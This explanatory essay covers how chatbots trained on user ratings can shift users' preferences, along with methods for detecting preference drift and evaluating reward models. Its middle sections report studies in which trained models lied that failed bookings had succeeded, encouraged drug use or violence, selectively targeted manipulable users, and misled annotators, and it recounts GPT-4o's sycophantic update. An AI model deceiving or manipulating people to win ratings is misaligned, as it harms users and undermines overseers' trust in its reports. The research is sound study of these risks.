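None of these studies follows the same people through several versions of an assistant that learns from their ratings. Qiu and colleagues say that earlier research mostly examined AI's one-way influence on people and neglected the feedback loop. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the differences produced by training would affect which model people choose.

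A direct test could extend randomised experiments that withhold a chatbot from some people. One group would have no access to the assistant, one would keep using the first version, and one would receive a series of versions trained on that group's ratings. At the end, all three groups would rate the same answers, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of retraining.

If taste returns to its origin as in the illustration, version one alone would shift it by a × b, while the retrained versions would eventually shift it by ab/(1 − a). Retraining would therefore double the effect of version one when a is 0.5 and multiply it by ten when a is 0.9. If users who had only version one ended up with the same tastes as users who had the retrained versions, retraining would have added nothing to version one's influence. The test might need many rounds, however, because when a is 0.9, taste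 moves only 41% of the way to its final value in the first five versions.

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run these experiments because they control their chatbots and can observe users for longer. They suggest outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. An experiment with the extension could show whether people adapt to a style, but the researchers would also have to retrain a model on those people's ratings to test the rest of the loop.

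## What does optimising a fixed reward encourage when people can be influenced?

A chatbot can shift its users' tastes even when training doesn't reward it for doing so, because repeated retraining is enough to create a feedback loop. But training can also reward this influence. If a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings over months of use, the chatbot may score better by making its users easier to please than by giving them what they first wanted. Whether the company should call that a success depends on whether users rate the chatbot by their original tastes or their changed ones, and the instruction to "maximise reward" doesn't specify which.

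### A person who changes with the system's actions

In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe this situation as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It adds a second state, θ, to the ordinary Markov decision process. This θ describes the person and can change, unlike the fixed θ of the paperclip game. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state because it covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each step works as follows:

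1. The world is in state s, the person is in state θ, and the system takes an action a.
2. Both states can change. The probability of reaching s′ and θ′ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the action can affect the person as well as the world.
3. Every possible θ has its own reward function R_θ, and these functions may give the same step different scores.

In the running example, s is the conversation so far, a is an answer, and θ includes the user's taste for length. Reading a long answer may change θ, and the user may then score that answer higher than she would have with her earlier taste.

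An ordinary objective adds up the reward over the horizon, the H steps for which the system plans. In a DR-MDP, someone must also choose a θ for each term in the sum, even if the system knows every reward function.

### Three verdicts on Bob

The example of Bob, who might come to believe conspiracy theories, shows how much the choice matters. At each step, the system either shows him a conspiracy theory or does nothing. If it shows him one, he becomes a believer for the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. As a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and a conspiracy theory at 100.

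Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose evaluation counts | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the first influencing action costs 100 because natural Bob judges it, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, constant influence therefore earns

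−100 + 100(H − 1)

while doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, that is 0 against 20. With three, it is 100 against 30, so influence pays once the horizon exceeds two steps. One table in the paper's appendix puts Bob's threshold a step earlier, which doesn't fit these payoffs. Under final reward, a single step is enough, since the new believer scores his own conversion at 100.

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to training a recommender on clicks, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Initial reward resembles fitting a reward model once and then training a chatbot against it over long conversations. Final reward resembles asking people to judge an interaction after it ends.

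Maximising real-time reward can go against even a preference that never changes. Suppose a person scores doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced scores doing nothing at 25 and being influenced at 20. The person prefers the system to do nothing by 5 points both before and after being influenced. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

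Comparisons would not show the rise of 20 in both scores, because they don't determine the overall level of reward at each date. Thumbs-up ratings might show it, but a chatbot trained on them could then get more reward by making people rate everything more generously.

### Serving the first preference

Optimising initial reward can cause preference lock-in, holding a person to the preferences they had when the system learned them. It may still seem safer, because the system gains nothing by changing the person's later evaluations, which don't count. If Bob believes in conspiracy theories at the start, the best policy under this objective shows them to him at every step. If he returned to his natural state, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time.

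In a more realistic example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model regularly might not help, because a user the system has kept in one state may report the same preference again.

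Maximising a person's initial reward can also turn them against the preference it reflects. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would hate it if he became one. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward will encourage him to write and keep him writing, even though he would then score every step at −10.

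The assistant changes Derek because he can achieve his ambition only by becoming someone who no longer has it. The change itself earns the assistant no reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later unhappiness in such examples can be arbitrarily large without affecting the best policy, because the initial reward function doesn't include it.

### How far ahead the system plans

Under real-time reward, longer horizons tend to favour influence because a one-off loss becomes small relative to a repeated gain. With Bob, the first influencing step loses 110 reward relative to doing nothing, and each later step gains 90.

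Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward functions in a finite, deterministic environment where influence is irreversible. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the influenced person than it could ever earn without influencing them, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers whenever the system stops. It also doesn't specify in general how long the horizon must be, and it applies no discount to later rewards. With a discount factor below 0.55 per step, influencing Bob would not increase the total discounted reward over any horizon.

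A short horizon removes influence that takes many steps to achieve or to make up for an initial loss of reward, but it leaves influence that raises reward immediately. Clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline wins a click today but makes the reader trust the service less tomorrow. A system that considers only the next click will choose the misleading headline every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But longer horizons could also make slower forms of influence worthwhile, such as building a habit of constant use.

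An example in their appendix shows that influence can be optimal only at intermediate horizons. Influence yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing yields 1 per step. Influence yields more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and doing nothing yields more for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may choose the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. If the company keeps retraining the prediction model on the results, the recommender can learn which videos lead to longer sessions, including those that do so by influencing the viewer. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the recommender would end up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session.

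### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to specify whose judgement counts.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person at that step | Can reward turning people into more generous judges |
| Final reward | The whole history's score from the person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
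| Initial reward | The whole history's score from the person at the start | Can lock preferences in, or change people as it would change Derek |
| Natural-shift reward | Scores from the states the person would have reached without the system | Cannot aim to improve on that course, and may still influence people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how the person would have changed | May permit little except doing nothing |
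| Myopic reward | The next step's score only | Allows clickbait and rules out useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one state that somebody considers correct | Somebody must choose the state, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on doing nothing that every possible state accepts | May permit only doing nothing |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every reward function the person could come to have to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

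This rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may persuade Taylor to choose either career. But the rule gives a veto to every self the person could become, however unlikely, so a single possible self that objects can prevent the assistant from helping at all.

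The examples of Bob and Derek show the trade-off. Optimising real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob if the horizon exceeds two steps. Optimising initial, natural-shift or myopic reward leaves natural Bob alone but pushes Derek into poetry, and optimising final reward can favour influencing both. The constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone, but they would also stop a personal trainer from nudging Diana, a tired client who is glad of the nudges once she has some energy, because her payoffs are the same as Bob's.

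Any objective that scores complete histories can be rewritten as a fixed reward if the system's state includes the history of both the world and the person. Using a fixed reward is therefore not in itself a mistake, but it is dangerous to adopt one without deciding how it should account for changes in the person.

### What the framework depends on

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves and used no human data. They also add scores from different versions of a person as if they were all on the same scale. If natural Bob's two scores were ten times larger, he would rank the options as before, but influencing him would never be optimal under real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

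The framework also needs a policy that does nothing. The definition of influence depends on one, as do natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean giving no reply, a very short reply or not existing. A long answer could pass the ParetoUD test against silence but fail it against a short answer. A recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

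The matches with real training methods are even looser, because they depend on what counts as a step. If each word of an answer is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, since a rater judges the answer after reading all of it. RLHF resembles myopic reward if each whole reply is a step. The first interpretation holds only if the answer changes the rater as she reads and she returns to her original state before the next answer.

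In their general argument for these matches, Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system's records reveal each person's cognitive state, but a pool of labels without dates or names doesn't reveal it. They suggest that training on such a pool maximises a mixture of many people's evaluations at many times, which may not match any state a real person could be in. The claim that RLHF rewards influence is therefore one plausible reading of the method. The theorem about long horizons matters most for systems that developers train over whole conversations, since standard RLHF scores one reply at a time.

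### Trained models and simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on user ratings would produce harmful influence in practice. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users would, and training made well-rated replies more likely.

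In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Users tended to rate the model lower when it reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to give it. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

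Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and behaved well with the rest. If, hypothetically, a harmful reply gained one point from a gameable user and lost one from anyone else, giving it to everybody would average −0.96 points per user, while giving it only to the gameable users would average +0.02. Training on pooled ratings can therefore teach a model to influence people differently, as long as it can tell them apart. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

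The safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change.

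These results came from horizons of one or two steps. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps showed no significant increase in harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that influence becomes more attractive over long horizons.

These experiments don't show altered preferences either. Each therapy conversation lasted a single reply, and the simulated users judged it by instructions that training never changed. The booking model gave users a false belief, which counts as a change in θ even though a deceived traveller still wants the same ticket.

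A third task came closer. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the trained model made them much more likely to do it. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers had written that enjoyment into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic. Overall, the study shows that training can teach a model to give harmful responses that earn better ratings.

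Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. These annotators, too, formed false beliefs about the answers rather than new preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem arose with real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

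The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and added newer data at the same time, so the new signal may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. It initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that the combination may have caused the problem.

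Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had rated it positively. Such trials compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. They can show that people rated the new responses more highly, but not whether the model changed what anyone wanted. The later complaints don't show a change in preferences either, since they may have come from different people, or from people who liked individual replies but grew tired of constant praise.

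OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the remedy for clickbait, and it could expose problems that users notice only after weeks. It could also increase the reward for gradually influencing users, because a user who rates ChatGPT after six months judges it with tastes that six months of use may have shaped.

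In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed that developers regulate how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, instead of trying to satisfy whatever preferences people have at one moment. They want a person's values to develop coherently, with accurate beliefs, protection from manipulation and the person's approval on reflection. Their proposal is conceptual, so it provides no evidence that training has led a model to alter preferences. Requiring accurate beliefs might rule out Bob's conversion, but it would not settle Derek's case, because neither the aspiring poet nor the unhappy one has to be mistaken about any fact.

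## How can drift be detected in a preference dataset?

A company has to know that something changed before it can decide whether to follow its users' new preferences or protect their old ones. Dated labels can reveal a change, repeated comparisons can show that it exceeds ordinary inconsistency, and comparison groups can help identify the cause.

### What to record with each label

Four records make the later tests possible, and a company can rarely reconstruct them afterwards:

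- The date of the judgement.
- A lasting identifier for the rater, so that the company can tell a change of mind from a change of staff.
- The version of the instructions that the rater was following.
- The exact model and settings behind each response.

Public datasets rarely contain all four. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to measure how often raters have no real preference. PRISM is a partial exception because it includes repeated ratings.

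The public log of Chatbot Arena votes is more useful. Chen and colleagues describe a release of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Each entry includes the time of the vote, the names of the two models, an identifier for the voter, the prompt's language and the length of each answer. The identifier comes from a network address, so people in the same office can share one, and a person who moves can have more than one. The log contains no prompt or answer text, so researchers can track how votes between two models change over time, but not votes between two particular answers.

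Even a model's name is an imperfect record of which model answered, since 23 of the 129 names in the log could refer to a model that changed. Chen and colleagues also checked 40 supposedly fixed models for trends in answer length, which might reveal a change in settings. Only eight passed their strict test.

### Anchor items

An anchor item is an identical comparison that raters see at different times. A basic design has four steps:

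1. Save a set of prompts, each with two answers, word for word.
2. Show each rater some of them twice within a short period, swapping the left and right answers and mixing them with ordinary work.
3. Show the same items to the same raters months later, under the same instructions.
4. Compare agreement between periods with agreement within them.

Suppose a rater chooses the long answer with probability p in January and q in June. Two January answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two June answers with probability q² + (1 − q)². A January answer agrees with a June answer with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is lower than the average of the other two by exactly

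(p − q)²

If the share of raters choosing the long answer falls from 75% to 70%, agreement falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the share shows the drift much more clearly. But if half the raters go from choosing the long answer 90% of the time to 10%, and the other half do the reverse, the overall share stays at 50% while agreement drops from 82% to 18%. A company therefore needs to check both figures.

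Memory can distort the comparison. Raters who remember an answer from ten minutes ago will repeat it, which inflates agreement within a session and makes the later drop in agreement look like drift. A second baseline, with repeats a few days apart, reduces this problem.

The choice of items also affects how easily drift can be detected. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences, well above the rate for slight ones, and the researchers then tested their models only on the strong ones. That makes sense for testing a model, but it leaves out close comparisons, which are more sensitive to drift. If every margin rises by 0.25 in log-odds, a 50% share becomes 56%, while a 95% share becomes only 96%. Detecting the second change would take about six times as many judgements.

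A preference dataset should include some items with known answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. If that rate fell over a year, carelessness would be a more likely cause than a change in taste. Chen and colleagues suggest using responses with known flaws to learn whether raters have raised their standards or are noticing more mistakes.

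### How many judgements?

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 75% to 70% in the share choosing the long answer on its anchor items. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation gives the number of judgements needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many judgements, whereas detecting a fall from 90% to 60% would take only about 30.

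The formula assumes independent judgements. If 125 raters each judge ten items, each rater's judgements probably aren't independent, because someone who likes one long answer tends to like other long answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between a rater's judgements, the company would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 2,400 per period.

Asking the same raters about the same item in both periods can reduce the number, because stable differences between people cancel out. The saving depends on how many people switch:

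| Raters who give a different answer in the second period | Raters needed, each answering once per period |
|---|---|
| 20% (12.5% switch away from the long answer, 7.5% towards it) | About 625 |
| 32% (18.5% away, 13.5% towards) | About 1,000 |
| 40% (as if the two answers were unrelated) | About 1,250 |

The middle row matches the inconsistency in the three-day retest, so the saving for chatbot answers may be modest. A fixed panel also can't show what new users want.

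Events that affect everyone at once also make the sample less informative. When Chen and colleagues allowed for shocks shared by all votes in a week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. Ignoring the shocks would have overstated the estimate's precision as much as counting each vote more than six times. A company that collects all its January anchors in one week could mistake an unusual week for drift, even with 1,250 judgements.

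### Train early, test late

Most archives contain no anchor items, but a company with dated labels can test whether old labels predict new ones. It holds out some comparisons from each half of the year, then trains one reward model on the remaining comparisons from the first half and another on an equal number of the remaining comparisons from the second. It then tests both models on both held-out sets.

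Suppose a model trained on early comparisons is right on 72% of early test comparisons and 64% of late ones. If a model trained on late comparisons gets 72% of the late test comparisons right, the late comparisons are as predictable as the early ones but follow a different pattern. If it also gets only 64%, the late comparisons may just be harder to predict, for instance because the chatbot's two answers have become more alike.

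Accuracy alone can miss a change in preferences if the majority still prefers the same answer. Suppose the share choosing the long answer falls from 90% to 60%. A model trained on the early data and one trained on the late data will both predict the long answer, and both will be right 60% of the time on late data. But they assign different probabilities to that answer, so their average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, would be 0.98 for the early model and 0.67 for the late one.

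The company can shuffle the dates at random and repeat the procedure many times to learn how large a gap chance would produce. A real gap larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is evidence of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* trained on early kidney choices and tested on later ones, but its main results include no shuffled comparison.

The shuffle has to keep related comparisons together. If a conversation produced five comparisons, shuffling them separately would put some in the training data and others in the test data. The shuffled tests would then be too easy, and the real gap would look too large. Shuffling whole weeks also allows for temporary shocks.

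A significant gap doesn't show that anyone's judgement changed, because new kinds of conversation could also cause it, as may have happened with Meta's batches.

### Fixed and dated models

A more formal test compares a fixed Bradley-Terry model with one that includes time, like the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model of Son and colleagues. If ℓ is the highest log-likelihood that a model can reach, the test statistic is

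Λ = 2 × [ℓ(dated model) − ℓ(fixed model)]

The dated model contains the fixed one as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. The test is whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the dated model has a separate margin for each of two periods. If nothing has changed and the judgements are independent, Λ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples. Observed shares of 75% and 70% give a Λ of 7.8 with 1,250 judgements per period, but only 0.6 with 100.

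For gradual drift, the dated model can give the margin a constant slope over time. This would detect a steady rise but could miss a preference that rose and then fell back.

The 3.84 threshold assumes a small model that is correct apart from the date. It doesn't apply to a neural reward model with billions of parameters, which can fit accidental patterns in each period. A company would have to test such models on comparisons left out of training and use shuffled dates to judge the difference in their results.

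### When nobody knows the date of the change

The company may not know where to divide the year. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, develop a method for locating change points, the dates at which Bradley-Terry scores jump from one set of fixed values to another. For any candidate date t, a likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much a split improves the fit:

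G(t) = ℓ(before t) + ℓ(from t onwards) − ℓ(whole record)

Each ℓ is the best that one fixed set of scores can achieve on that part of the record. If there is only one change, the date with the largest G is the natural estimate. When there are several, they can hide one another, as when a preference shifts and later returns. The main method of Li and colleagues therefore searches over every way of dividing the record into periods and picks the one that minimises

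−(sum of ℓ over the periods) + γ × (number of periods)

An extra period is worthwhile only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than γ. This threshold is chosen by finding change points in the odd-numbered comparisons and checking the result on the even-numbered ones.

The method estimates dates but gives no p-value. Doubling G puts it on the same scale as Λ, but the 3.84 threshold still isn't valid because the largest of several hundred values will often exceed it by chance. Repeating the search on shuffled dates would give a better threshold.

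Its guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- Each outcome is independent of the others, given the scores.
- Every comparison is a random draw from the same fixed set of pairs, and those pairs connect all the items.
- The Bradley-Terry model is correct between changes.
- The changes are abrupt, and large and far enough apart for the number of items. With more items, the data needed grow roughly with the square of that number.

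When one chatbot replaces another, raters compare different answers, which is likely to break the second assumption. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the method could then report a change point even though nobody had changed their mind.

In simulations with ten items and three changes, 500 comparisons apart, the method found exactly three changes in all 100 trials, and its largest error in dating a change averaged nine comparisons. Those changes were drastic, such as a complete reversal of the ranking. In a harder test with 20 items and 800 comparisons between changes, only half the items swapped scores each time. The method found the right number of changes in 67 of 100 trials, with an average error of 363 comparisons.

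Li and colleagues also applied the method to basketball results from 1980 to 2016. It found seven changes, including one in 1998, the year Michael Jordan retired, after which the Chicago Bulls fell from the highest score to the lowest. A company could similarly check whether the method finds the date when the company revised its instructions.

Any Bradley-Terry test of this kind will miss some changes. In an example from Li and colleagues, A's win rate against B falls from 60% to 55%, A's rate against C rises from 80% to 85%, and B's rate against C falls from 70% to 65%. Every pair's win rate has changed, but each item's average is the same as before. They use the example to criticise a simpler method based on averages. But if all pairs are sampled equally, the Bradley-Terry fit also depends only on those averages, so it wouldn't change either. Testing each pair separately would detect the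 change.

The method also needs items that recur, and chatbots rarely repeat an answer exactly. A company could treat each model as an item or describe answers by features such as length. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) covers change detection for comparisons that come with additional measured variables.

### Separating the causes

Holding one factor fixed at a time can show how much each possible cause contributed to a change. Suppose the share choosing the long answer rises from 40% in January to 90% in December, as in the running example, and the company's instructions stay the same.

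| What the company holds fixed | Hypothetical result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Items: December's raters relabel January's comparisons | They choose the long answer 70% of the time | 20 of the 50 points come from input shift |
| Items and raters: people who worked in both months relabel January's comparisons | Their share rises from 40% to 55% | 15 points come from changes within people, and the other 15 from turnover |
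| Items, raters and exposure: a randomly chosen group works all year without using the chatbot | Their share rises from 40% to 50% | The chatbot caused about 5 of the 15 points |

The split depends partly on the order of the steps, because a new team might differ from the old one more on December's questions than on January's. The raters who stayed may also be unusual. If the instructions had changed, some raters would have to judge the same items under both versions.

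Raters in the unexposed group would still see the chatbot's answers while labelling, so their anchor items should come from other sources where possible. None of these comparisons shows whether the remaining change is a new preference or a new way of making choices, because labels alone can't distinguish the two.

### An audit of Chatbot Arena

An audit can look for drift in an existing log by comparing votes on the same pair of models over time. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% across the dataset. The share rose between 2023 and 2024 in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison.

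Turnover doesn't explain the whole rise. Among 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within identifiers. New voters also arrived with higher standards, since the share on first votes rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. The rise within identifiers strengthens the case that individuals changed, though frequent voters on such a site may not resemble ordinary users.

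Input shift is harder to exclude without the text of the prompts. Controlling for prompt language, difficulty and length reduced the trend only to 1.57 points, and the trend was 1.30 points for easy English prompts. Prompts flagged as very common are the closest thing in the log to repeated prompts. The estimate for that group was similar, at 1.61 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

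There is good evidence that comparisons stayed stable only for 2024. That year, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a single winner changed by somewhere between −1.9 and +1.9 points. During 2023, when there were far fewer votes, its share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level before partly recovering. A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. If voters came to prefer longer answers, for example, the stronger model would gain in pairs where its answer was longer and lose in pairs where its answer was shorter.

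Unchanged models can serve as rough anchors. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the results of 18 models for the drift in other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend. Chen and colleagues note that fixed prompts and answers would make a stricter anchor than fixed models.

The log has no unexposed group, but the site chose which models each voter saw, so a limited test of influence is possible. Seeing a stronger model in one vote did not make people judge more harshly in the next. Slower influence remains possible, but the log can't be used to test for it. It doesn't record which other AI systems people used, and the models on the site improved so steadily over time that their effect can't be separated from that of other changes in the same period.

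## What can fixed benchmarks and simulated raters not show?

Chen and colleagues could detect harsher judging because visitors to Chatbot Arena kept casting new votes on old models. Most benchmarks for reward models store the verdicts along with the answers, so a reward model's score stays the same even if people's preferences change. Experiments that replace human raters with an unchanging model can't detect such changes either. Both methods can expose other faults in a reward model, including some that would look like drift if real people were judging.

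### Stored pairs and stored verdicts

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each of its 2,985 main items consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure how well the model estimates the strength of a preference.

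Lambert and colleagues wanted benchmark items with a verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. They write that a good reward model "stably assigns credit" to good and bad content and should pick the verifiably better answer every time. This standard is sensible for code, but applying it to a choice between a long answer and a short one would assume that the better answer stays the same.

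Choosing test items with a clear answer also has a practical purpose. On older test sets of human preferences, accuracy tops out at 60–70% because annotators disagree. If 65% of raters prefer one answer, a reward model that always predicts that answer will match only 65% of the labels. Items with a clear answer avoid this limit, but they leave out close comparisons, where a change in preferences would be easiest to detect.

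*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, follows the same principle. It gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, usually one right and three wrong, so guessing scores about 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best averaged 84.1%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. Time could affect some of the stored answers more than others.

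| Area | Items | How the researchers settled the right answer | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | Nothing, unless the answer key is wrong |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | A program checks the text | Nothing |
| Staying on topic | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt | Very little |
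| Questions with several right answers, such as colours of the rainbow | 102 | Manual check | Very little |
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate | A change in the facts, such as who holds an office |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and human checks | A change in what people think a chatbot should refuse |

Malik and colleagues avoided using human preferences as the standard because preferences are subjective, and they took a conservative approach to safety questions on which users might disagree. These choices make the scores a more reliable measure of correctness. They also mean that two reward models might get the same score even if a company fit one to users' preference for short answers in January and the other to their preference for long answers in December.

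### Items that depend on taste

A benchmark built from stored human votes would measure raters' preferences only at the date they voted. Suppose it stores January's votes from the running example, when raters chose the long answer 40% of the time. A reward model that always favours the short answer would score 60%, and one that always favours the long answer would score 40%. On December's votes, the short-answer model would score 10% and the long-answer model 90%, but the benchmark would still rank the short-answer model first because it uses January's votes.

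*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the best-known benchmark of this type. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena and a separate set of answers that a program can check. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that, of the benchmarks it uses, only PPE's human votes capture users' subjective preferences.

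A reward model can do well on questions with lasting answers and still predict human votes poorly. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which averages 72.5% on RewardBench 2, scores only 43.3% in *Open Rubric System* on what appears to be the Chinese-language part of PPE's votes, where guessing would score 50%. Language may explain part of the gap. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes on different kinds of prompt. The models predicted the winner for 87.5% and 70.8% of mathematics prompts, but only 74.2% and 59.6% of general ones. Accuracy on coding prompts, however, was no better than on general ones.

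Some benchmarks vary style deliberately. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes right and wrong answers in several styles to test whether a reward model is responding to presentation instead of substance. Such a test could show that a reward model had learnt to favour length, but not whether raters now want longer answers, because it treats any influence of style as a bias.

### Do high scores lead to better chatbots?

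A benchmark is useful to a developer if it predicts which reward model will train the best chatbot. Frick and colleagues used human judges to test whether benchmarks do this. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned the scores into nine sets of preferences, then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with direct preference optimization. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the trained models.

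Four of the nine reward models produced chatbots that people liked no better than the original. The reward models' accuracy on the stored human votes best predicted how people ranked the chatbots, and PPE overall had a reported correlation of 0.77 with that ranking. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it, but the experiment included only high-scoring reward models, so this doesn't mean a low score is desirable.

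The figure of 0.77 is imprecise, because with nine chatbots a conventional 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one is likely to look better than it is. Still, their result suggests that human votes contain information that tests of correctness miss.

Malik and colleagues compared far more reward models, but mostly without human judges. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. The models' average performance on these tests correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. Most of the tests cover mathematics, code, facts or following instructions, so the result mainly shows that models that do well on some questions with answers that don't change over time also do well on others.

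Benchmark scores predicted chatbot quality less well when the researchers trained chatbots by reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good chatbots. Some top-scoring reward models produced worse chatbots because they came from a different family of language models than the chatbot. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that equally accurate reward models can produce chatbots of quite different quality.

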